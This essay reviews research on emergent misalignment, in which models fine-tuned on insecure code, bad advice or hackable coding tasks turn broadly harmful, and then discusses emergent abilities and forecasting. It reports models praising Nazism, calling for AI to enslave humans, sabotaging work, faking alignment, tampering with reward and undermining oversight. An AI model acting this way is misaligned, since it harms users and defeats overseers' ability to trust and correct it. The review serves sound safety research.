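Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, as they report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026). In each task, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with insecure code without mentioning the vulnerability. For example, when a user asks for a function that copies a file, the assistant's code copies the file and then lets anybody on the computer change it. The researchers removed everything that mentioned security, so nothing in the data looks openly hostile.

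On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They collected many answers to each question and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it fitted human values. They discarded answers scoring below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, and others said that AI should enslave humans. Fine-tuning on the same data produced misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time in the newer GPT-4.1 and had almost no effect on the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

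The rate depends on which eight questions the researchers selected. They had also registered 48 other questions in advance, which produced fewer misaligned answers. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, a referee points out that on the registered questions every model except GPT-4o was misaligned about 3 percent of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 scored much higher on those questions, and that the exact size of the effect mattered less than the fact that it existed. That seems fair for a discovery, but it means nobody should quote the 20 percent as a general rate.

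### What the controls rule out

Many kinds of training change a model, so the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on three comparison datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | What the user asks for | What the assistant supplies | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary coding help | Code with an unmentioned vulnerability | Yes |
| Secure code | Ordinary coding help | Sound code | No |
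| Jailbreak fine-tuning | Something harmful | What the user asked for | No |
| Insecure code on request | Code with a vulnerability, for example for a class | The same insecure code | No |

The secure-code models show that fine-tuning on code is harmless by itself. The insecure-code models are easy to confuse with jailbroken models, but they failed differently. They usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

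The comparison with requested vulnerabilities is the most informative, because the assistant's code is the same and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent the data seems to show matters more than the content. Hiding a security hole in a stranger's program suggests bad intent in a way that writing a faulty example for a class does not. A referee thought this explanation assumed too much understanding on the model's part. A request that mentions a class may be a strong harmless cue that outweighs whatever the model would otherwise have learned. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same result.

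The effect also appeared in models without safety training, which had also been suspected of causing the problem by teaching models a sharp contrast between good and bad behavior. One was a version of the Qwen coding model that had only been pretrained. It answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, which made it harder to tell a misaligned answer from ordinary insecure code. OpenAI researchers provided cleaner evidence by finding the effect in chat models without safety training.

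### Numbers, bad advice and harmless tastes

Betley and colleagues then tried data with hardly any meaning. They told a model to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers, and it often added numbers such as 666 and 911. They deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The fine-tuned model was misaligned mainly when a question had the same format as the training data. Fine-tuning on sequences from a model without the evil instruction had almost no effect.

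Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London produced higher rates of misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports than by fine-tuning them on insecure code. Sara Hooker, who leads the research institute Cohere Labs, told the magazine that the work shows how effectively people can steer a model toward any objective, good or bad.

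OpenAI researchers also mixed good and bad examples and found that broad misalignment required at least 75 percent of the code to be insecure, but only 25 percent of the medical advice to be bad. Companies that check their data are unlikely to reach either level by accident, as Betley and colleagues concede, but a company that buys training data generated by another model might.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce emergent misalignment. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes and on crude jokes about excrement, then asked them the eight standard questions. They counted 54 misaligned answers among 918 coherent ones (5.9 percent) for the unpopular tastes and 47 among 1,039 (4.5 percent) for the toilet humor. An earlier experiment with openly misaligned code had produced 4 percent.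 If harmless data produces as much misalignment as harmful data, intent cannot be the whole explanation. Rates this low also depend heavily on the AI judge, which may mark an odd answer as a bad one.

### Cheating in realistic training

Companies have no good reason to fine-tune their products on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code, but coding agents do learn to cheat in ordinary training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this cheating could have the same effect. They taught a model about ways to cheat on tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew an agent could hack. The model learned to hack them. It also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be better aligned than it was, although the training had not rewarded any of this.

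Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes an odd remedy for the wider misbehavior, which went away when the training prompts asked the model to cheat. This closely matches the comparison in which users openly asked for insecure code.

The researchers chose hackable tasks and gave the model the knowledge to hack them, so the study shows that ordinary-looking training can cause broad misalignment but not how often it does. When OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a model on hacks from real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

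### Personas inside the model

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each list as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They then guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. They can also steer the model by adding a feature to the activations or removing it, and see how the answers change.

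Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-4o. They found that the most effective way to make the original model misaligned was to add one feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature. In the pretraining data, the texts that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, it was most active on those that ask the model to play a different character. In their account, GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from ordinary text before anyone fine-tuned it, and training on insecure code made one of them more prominent.

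In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made a normal model misaligned in up to 62 percent of answers, and steering could also bring a misaligned model back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is good evidence about what the features represent, but weaker evidence that those stories created them.

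OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakened some features, and that restoring them could realign the model. Removing many of the same features from a normal model did little to make it misaligned, so losing them is probably only part of the cause.

If the villain personas come from pretraining, a developer might hope to solve the problem there. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested something close to this by varying how much of the pretraining text described well-behaved and badly behaved AI. This improved the models' ordinary behavior, but all four models still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. That does not refute the persona account, because fiction and history contain many villains who are not AI systems.

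### Why the general change is easier to learn

The persona account explains where a general tendency to do harm might come from, but not why fine-tuning strengthens that tendency when a narrow one would fit the data equally well. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn "give bad advice" or "give bad advice about medicine". Every training example is medical, so none penalizes the broader lesson.

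Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, showed that a model can learn the narrow lesson if the training procedure forces it to. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = error on the harmful data + λ · KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference. With this penalty, the model gave bad advice on the training subject, but its behavior on other subjects mostly did not change.

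When they compared the two solutions, the general one reached a lower loss, held up better when disturbed, and had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore tends to find it first. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports similar evidence from tests of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset. None kept the training loss as low while leaving the model better aligned on other subjects.

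### Persona selection as inference

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, fine-tuning data is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99. A malicious character hides a hole in its code 90 percent of the time, and an honest one leaves a hole by mistake 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18:

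odds after n examples = (1/99) · 18ⁿ

After three examples, the probability of a malicious Assistant is 98 percent. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often, so each example leaves the odds at 1 to 99. The controls fit this pattern, which also explains why asking for the cheating in training made Anthropic's model behave better.

The calculation predicts that after 6,000 examples the Assistant should be malicious nearly every time, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only a fifth of the selected questions and continued to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, and the model may have settled on a mixture of characters, some careless or sarcastic rather than malicious.

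### Where the misalignment appears

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, as any other learned behavior would, and that the original model's activations show which prompts are similar. They reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. Their test has four steps.

1. Run the original model on the prompts in the harmful dataset, record its activations at one layer, and average them.
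2. Run it on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, chosen because a model could answer them harmfully. Measure how far each prompt's activations lie from the average.
3. Fine-tune the model on the harmful dataset, and have an AI judge score its answers to the 822 prompts for evil.
4. Sort the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and compare each group's distance with its average score.

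They repeated this for 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer group always scored higher. In the original models, the correlation was close to zero.

The result is strong, but two choices make it look stronger. Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation, although they show that many other layers also work. They also average over groups, which removes much of the noise in individual answers, so the distance predicts a single answer less well than −0.73 suggests. The distance also failed as a predictor when the researchers added random word fragments to the end of a prompt, which sometimes changed the answers a lot. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' own scores did better on those prompts, but nobody could have calculated it before fine-tuning.

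Li and colleagues also rewrote datasets in another format while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into code. This cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. Since the standard test questions also ask for advice, this result helps explain why advice datasets are so effective at causing misalignment.

They then questioned Soligo and colleagues' finding that different datasets all strengthen one general tendency. The direction in the activations for medical advice was very similar to the one for financial advice but almost unrelated to the one for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

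Finally, they told ordinary models to be evil and scored their answers to the same kind of prompts. Distance from the training data had no consistent relationship to how evil these answers were. If fine-tuning had simply turned the model into a villain, its answers should have shown the same pattern. The difference is good evidence against a complete change of character. The fine-tuned model could still have taken on a character that appears mostly in situations resembling the training data, which would also fit Betley and colleagues' finding that misaligned answers became more common when a question looked like the training examples.

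### How sturdy the effect is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on risky and on safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model misaligned, as expected. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. The researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again with each round of risky advice.

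The cure depended on a superficial feature of the data. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole phenomenon is brittle, but state that their results do "not imply that EM is absent". They worked mainly with one model and one dataset. Their experiment mainly undermines the hope that a little good data permanently protects a model.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, criticize the usual measurement, which puts everything into one rate. Their benchmark scores eight behaviors separately: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). It leaves out test prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice gets no score for more bad medical advice. For each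 behavior it calculates

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20 to 60 percent is a shift of 0.5. The table gives average shifts over 13 datasets for five of the eight models, together with the change in scores on ordinary tests of ability.

| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
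| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The overall figure for Gemma-4-31B does not show most of the change in its honesty. Similarly, averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code dataset produced a rate of zero on the standard eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The rate on the standard questions does track the overall size of the effect well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but two fine-tuned models with the same rate often differed widely on at least one behavior.

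Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and Ministral's high score on the benchmark may partly reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided misalignment because the fine-tuning method worked on only part of its unusual design.

The benchmark also found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, which casts doubt on the name "emergent". Betley and colleagues defend the word in the supplement to their article, arguing that larger models generally show more of the effect, as they did in several earlier comparisons. A referee wanted a plainer term such as "narrow-to-wide misalignment", but other papers had already adopted the original one.

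### What earlier research had described

The Nature referees also asked whether any of several related earlier works had already covered the finding. The question here is whether any of them would have led a developer to look for harmful answers to harmless questions.

**Fine-tuning that weakens safety.** Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the training data was harmless. One referee considered this well known. A developer who took this finding seriously would have repeated the refusal tests after every round of fine-tuning, but the insecure-code models would have passed most of them. Rao and colleagues did roughly this when they ran a standard jailbreak benchmark on their models, and they found no strong sign of misalignment.

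**A single direction for refusal.** In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. The same referee argued that nobody should be surprised if narrow data could remove refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues answered that their models had not lost the ability to refuse, and the jailbreak comparison supports them. Still, the 2024 finding showed that one internal direction can control a behavior across many subjects. A similar mechanism could explain emergent misalignment, although the finding itself was about refusal.

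**Goal misgeneralization** occurs when a system learns a goal that scores well in training but differs from the intended one in new situations. Another referee observed that almost any misaligned goal could then count as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues replied that their models did not seem to have a goal. In one test, whether the models gained or lost points made no important difference. The older idea of goal misgeneralization predicts that training will generalize in unwanted ways, but that prediction is too general to give anyone a reason to ask a coding model about marriage.

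**Data poisoning.** An attacker who adds bad examples to training data can make a model misbehave. According to Betley and colleagues, the poisoned models in earlier studies misbehaved on requests similar to the poisoned ones. Screening the data, the natural safeguard, would have failed here because OpenAI's own checks on fine-tuning data did not flag the insecure code as malicious.

The referee who raised goal misgeneralization also mentioned the "Waluigi effect", which may be the closest precursor. According to this informal argument, which circulated online in 2023, training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out, because the model learns most of what the opposite is like by learning the good character. The argument includes a mechanism that applies to language models. But its usual examples were users who coaxed out the bad character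 with prompts, and it included no reason to think that faulty code would do the same.

There was a more direct warning about cheating. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks the models could game, starting with simple flattery. A small share of the time, the models went on to tamper with their own reward without being trained to. The researchers described mild cheating leading to serious cheating, but not to hostility on unrelated subjects.

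### Predictable once known

The description "after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of flawed example, a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions on other subjects" fits the test in this case, and anyone could design a measurement from it. None of the earlier work gives that description together with a reason to expect the behavior. Betley and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had predicted it. They have an interest in believing so, but a pre-registered survey of experts supports their claim. Soligo and colleagues report that the survey "failed to predict this result", which they take as a sign of how poorly researchers understand what models learn from training data. If the survey named the outcome, and so suggested it to the experts, its failure is even stronger evidence that they did not expect the behavior.

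The finding therefore counts as "unforeseen by anyone" before February 2025, when its first version appeared, though one older document could overturn that verdict. From then on, developers faced uncertainty. When Anthropic's researchers studied cheating, they knew about the category but not whether realistic training would produce it.

Li and colleagues show that where the misalignment appears is predictable. They used open models and measurements of a kind that researchers already had in 2024, so someone could have found the pattern earlier. But their method starts with prompts that a model could answer harmfully and ends with a score for evil, so the person using it must already suspect that fine-tuning on code or medical advice might make a model evil. The distance then shows only which prompts are most at risk.

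Forecasting is hard even when the category of misbehavior is named. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked leading AI models whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehavior. They scored the forecasts by how often a case where the misbehavior increased received a higher probability than a case where it did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.65, more than a year after emergent misalignment was discovered. A purpose-built forecaster reached 0.80. It combines an AI agent's judgments of how strongly and how broadly the dataset encourages misbehavior with the model's tendencies before fine-tuning and how often each misbehavior had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs.

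This forecasting method helps developers check a dataset before training on it, though Chen and colleagues measured misbehavior only with multiple-choice questions. It covers 16 kinds of misbehavior that people had already named, and for those it turns some of the uncertainty into something closer to risk. It gives no forecast for kinds that nobody has named.

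## Whether sudden onset is an effect of measurement

An onset can be unknown because nobody could have predicted it, or because people were watching a score that gave no warning. The difference matters for in-context learning after 2019 and cheating by coding agents, since both count as foreseen categories with an unknown onset. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford University argued that many sudden onsets come from how researchers score models. If they are right, a developer with a better score could have predicted some of these onsets and had less excuse for being surprised.

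### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Most of the later debate uses this definition. The paper adds that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, the score stays at the level of random guessing up to some model size and then climbs well above it.

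The claim about prediction does not follow from the definition. Water at 60 degrees does not boil, but anyone who tracks its temperature as it heats can work out when it will. Whether emergent abilities are unpredictable depends on whether we can measure something in smaller models that indicates when the abilities will appear.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from models built by OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and others. For each ability it lists, the table gives the smallest model in a family to show it.

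| Ability | Model family | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from writing out the steps of an eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Benefit from writing out the steps of a math word problem | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Not repeating common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
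| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion |

Specialists can misjudge why a model fails when they don't know at what scale an ability will appear. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the Word in Context test when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM with the same general design as GPT-3 but far more computation. The largest version scored well above chance, so GPT-3 had lacked the ability because of its scale.

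The size at which an ability appears holds at best for one family of models. On 14 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion weights and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored close to chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion scored above it. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data and a design that handled digits differently.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" acknowledged that gradual improvement can look like a jump if a test gives credit only for a perfectly correct long answer. It examined six emergent tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, and found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores had not improved. According to the paper, however, this neither explained the jumps nor made it possible to predict the model size at which one would occur.

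### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the measurement problem their main explanation. (Rylan Schaeffer also led the later study of image jailbreaks that failed to transfer.) They start from the fact that a model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. Suppose the correct answer has 10 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right, which researchers call exact match, is then

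exact match = p¹⁰

| Probability of each token (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Log-probability of the whole answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −6.93 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | −2.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

Every column but the last shows the models improving gradually. Someone who sees only the last column will think that the weakest model cannot do the task at all and that the strongest has nearly mastered it. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the exact-match probability, so it contains the same information on a scale where small values remain visible. Its negative is the loss on the answer.

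Small tests and a shortage of large models make the jump look sharper. On a test of 100 questions, a model that has a 0.001 probability of an exact match on each question will score zero about nine times in ten, and the researcher will report that it lacks the ability. On 10,000 questions, it will get about ten right. A model family may also have only four or five sizes, so a steep but continuous rise can fall entirely between two of them.

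Multiple-choice tests cause a similar problem even though the answer is a single token. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.24 and the best wrong option 0.26 scores nothing for that question. With the two probabilities swapped, it gets full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that tokens are independent, but they admit this is false. A mistake in one digit of a sum often goes with a mistake in the next. They make the assumption because the resulting curves closely resemble the published ones.

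### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two examples in the prompt. Scored by exact match, they showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. On that measure the models improved steadily with size. When the researchers generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance by exact match, and scores fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

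This is their best evidence, because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. They had no access to the outputs of most other models, so they turned to published results from BIG-bench. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed an emergent ability, and more than 92 percent of the abilities that Jason Wei had listed by hand appeared under two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That percentage is limited evidence, because any metric used for many tasks will have many examples of emergence, whatever causes it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes their numerical cutoff for calling a result emergent as stringent, which reduces the number of metrics that qualify.

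They could check Google's LaMDA more directly because BIG-bench contains its outputs. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns to the options. The jumps disappeared.

Finally, they deliberately produced emergent abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. The same thing happened with networks that read handwritten characters when the researchers credited a network only for getting every character in a set right.

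The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the published ones, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. By their figures, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations people could have searched, and a few of those would probably show a jump by chance.

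### When only the whole answer counts

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the argument fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still presents the question as contested. One reason is that people often care about the measure that jumps. An accountant needs every digit of a sum to be correct, and one wrong character can stop a program from working.

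The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, that emergence is both real and a mirage. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from near zero to near certainty. Someone who measures the height of her jumps can foresee this change.

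A coach can predict when an athlete will clear a hurdle because the coach knows that hurdling depends on how high the athlete can jump. We may not have a similar measure for tasks that require a long chain of reasoning, where a model has to complete many steps in order and one mistake can ruin the rest. Barak points out that we may not know how to break such a task into steps until a person or a model has solved it. So even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not tell us which new tasks it will solve.

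In an example from his own research, networks learned the parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions in a string of bits is odd or even. The loss itself dropped abruptly, along with the error rate. Progress was gradual in the weights attached to the positions that mattered, but a researcher could track those weights only by already knowing the positions, which were what the network had to find.

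A Stanford seminar discussed the same argument in March 2026. Its slides, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), add that sudden transitions are common in mathematics. For example, if someone draws random lines between points, large groups of points that are all connected to one another appear quite abruptly as the share of lines grows. The slides also note that the argument assumes an underlying scaling law. If the loss does not follow a smooth curve, no choice of metric will produce one.

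A smooth average could also hide sudden changes. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and colleagues that networks learn many separate small skills. If each skill arrives suddenly but at a different network size, the average over thousands of them would still look smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues think the idea deserves more study, and the mirage argument does not rule it out.

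### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

The most direct challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were large models early in training or smaller ones that had seen more text.

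On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two collections of school and professional exam questions and two sets of math word problems), every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed.

To test whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they showed that this improvement did not come from knowing the answers. For example, a model that always puts 70 percent on option A and 10 percent on each of the other three has an average Brier score of 1.02 if the right answers are spread evenly among the options. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75, although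 it is still guessing. Only scores below 0.75 show that it has learned something about the subject.

So a smooth metric can improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. This might explain some of the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA using the same score, though Du and colleagues did not test LaMDA. The 2025 survey also disputes the claim that the emergent abilities "evaporate".

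What Du and colleagues found is better described as a bend than a jump, because scores rose gradually once they had started to rise. It is still a serious problem for forecasting, since a flat line gives no hint of where it will bend. Once a threshold is known, it can be combined with a scaling law. With the formula L(N) = L₀ + a · N^(−b) and a threshold loss η, the ability should appear at

N* = (a / (η − L₀))^(1/b)

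With b at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so if a developer overestimates the gap between η and L₀ by 10 percent, the predicted size is too small by a factor of about 2.6. Nobody knows where the threshold is until someone has trained a model past it. Du and colleagues add that losses from different training texts are not directly comparable, so a developer can't simply apply the figure of 2.2 to another company's models.

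### Emergence without a jump

In the study of complex systems, "emergence" has an older meaning that does not involve sudden change. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains it with fluids. In principle, one could describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, but an engineer can predict how it will flow from its pressure and total mass. The flow is emergent because this much shorter description is enough to predict it.

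By this standard, both sides were arguing about the wrong evidence. Krakauer and colleagues mention that accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 percent in a model with 13 billion weights to 80 percent in one with 175 billion, but neither a steep curve nor a smooth one would settle whether addition emerged. That would require showing that the network had reorganized internally in a way that allows a simpler description. They find fairly persuasive an unpublished result that the statistical pattern of the weights in image networks changed from one type to another at a particular point. In language models, the closest equivalent is arguably induction heads, the paired attention heads that complete repeated patterns.

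Some of the dispute over emergence is therefore ambiguity in Stirling's sense, because people who agree on every score can still disagree about what the word means. But the older meaning is also useful for foresight. With a short, accurate description of how a model works, researchers could predict its behavior without testing it on every task, as an engineer can predict the flow through a pipe before anyone builds it. They do not have such a description for large language models.

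### Forecasts from smooth measures

If a model's loss on a task's answers falls steadily with size, the mirage argument implies that developers can use the loss to forecast success rates. Suppose the loss per token halves each time the model becomes four times larger. A model with 1 billion weights has a loss of 0.69 and gets a whole ten-token answer right 0.1 percent of the time. With 4 billion weights, the loss is 0.35 and the success rate is 3 percent. A developer who has built only these two models can project losses of 0.17 at 16 billion weights and 0.087 at 64 billion, which correspond to success rates of 18 and 42 percent. The small models' success rates alone would be a poor guide.

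Performance on real tests is harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and another group of colleagues examined 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families. They found that each step in converting log-probabilities into a multiple-choice score weakened the relationship with scale. A model answers correctly when it gives the right option a higher probability than each wrong one. If the probability of the right answer rises smoothly from 0.30 to 0.40 while that of one wrong answer rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the model goes from answering correctly to answering incorrectly. A forecaster would therefore also need to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

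In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task that the models could not yet do from a prompt. The fine-tuned models showed the ability at a smaller size than models that were only prompted. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data and fitted a curve to estimate when larger models would manage the task without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, this sometimes predicted correctly whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Developers often take larger steps than that. GPT-3, for example, had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2.

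In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic studied a kind of onset that comes from wider use rather than larger models. A behavior can be so rare that a test of a few thousand prompts would miss it, but millions of users would eventually run into it. The researchers measured each test prompt's probability of producing such a behavior, even when it was far too small to detect by sampling replies, and tracked how the highest probability grew as they tried more prompts.

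Their method assumes that −log(−log p), where p is that highest probability, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 1 in 100 million, the worst of 1,000 a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst of 10,000 a probability of 1 in 100. The exponent halves each time, from 8 to 4 to 2, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1 in 10. The researchers reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times more prompts than they had tested, for behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry. The forecast holds only if later users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so it does not cover someone deliberately searching for a jailbreak.

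### When the trend itself changes

All these methods extend a line, so they fail if the line bends. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published evidence of such a bend in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

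Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Extending the old line from February would have given a drop of less than 0.02 by late November. At the new rate the drop was almost 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. A scaling law alone gives no reason to expect this acceleration, because each further increase in size removes less error.

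One possible explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind its own trend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it released two years of research at once, and then trained larger models in quick succession. The user does not claim to be certain, but thinks a more dramatic explanation should be accepted only if it is better than this one. This explanation fits the timing quite well.

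If that is what happened, the loss may have kept its usual relationship to size and computation while its relationship to the calendar changed. A developer planning its next model would then still have a usable forecast, but a regulator trying to predict the year an ability would appear would not, because the date also depends on when companies decide to spend money and fix their problems. The size of the change is uncertain, since the second line is based on a few months of models from one company, scored on one kind of text.

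### What has to come before the forecast

A smooth metric can therefore make a behavior's onset predictable, at least while the trend lasts. In Stirling's terms, it moves the behavior from uncertainty toward risk. But someone has to name a behavior before anyone can measure it. If that is right, no metric can move a behavior out of ignorance, and the mirage argument, even if completely correct, does not make surprises of that kind more foreseeable. The four behaviors are a reasonable test of this.

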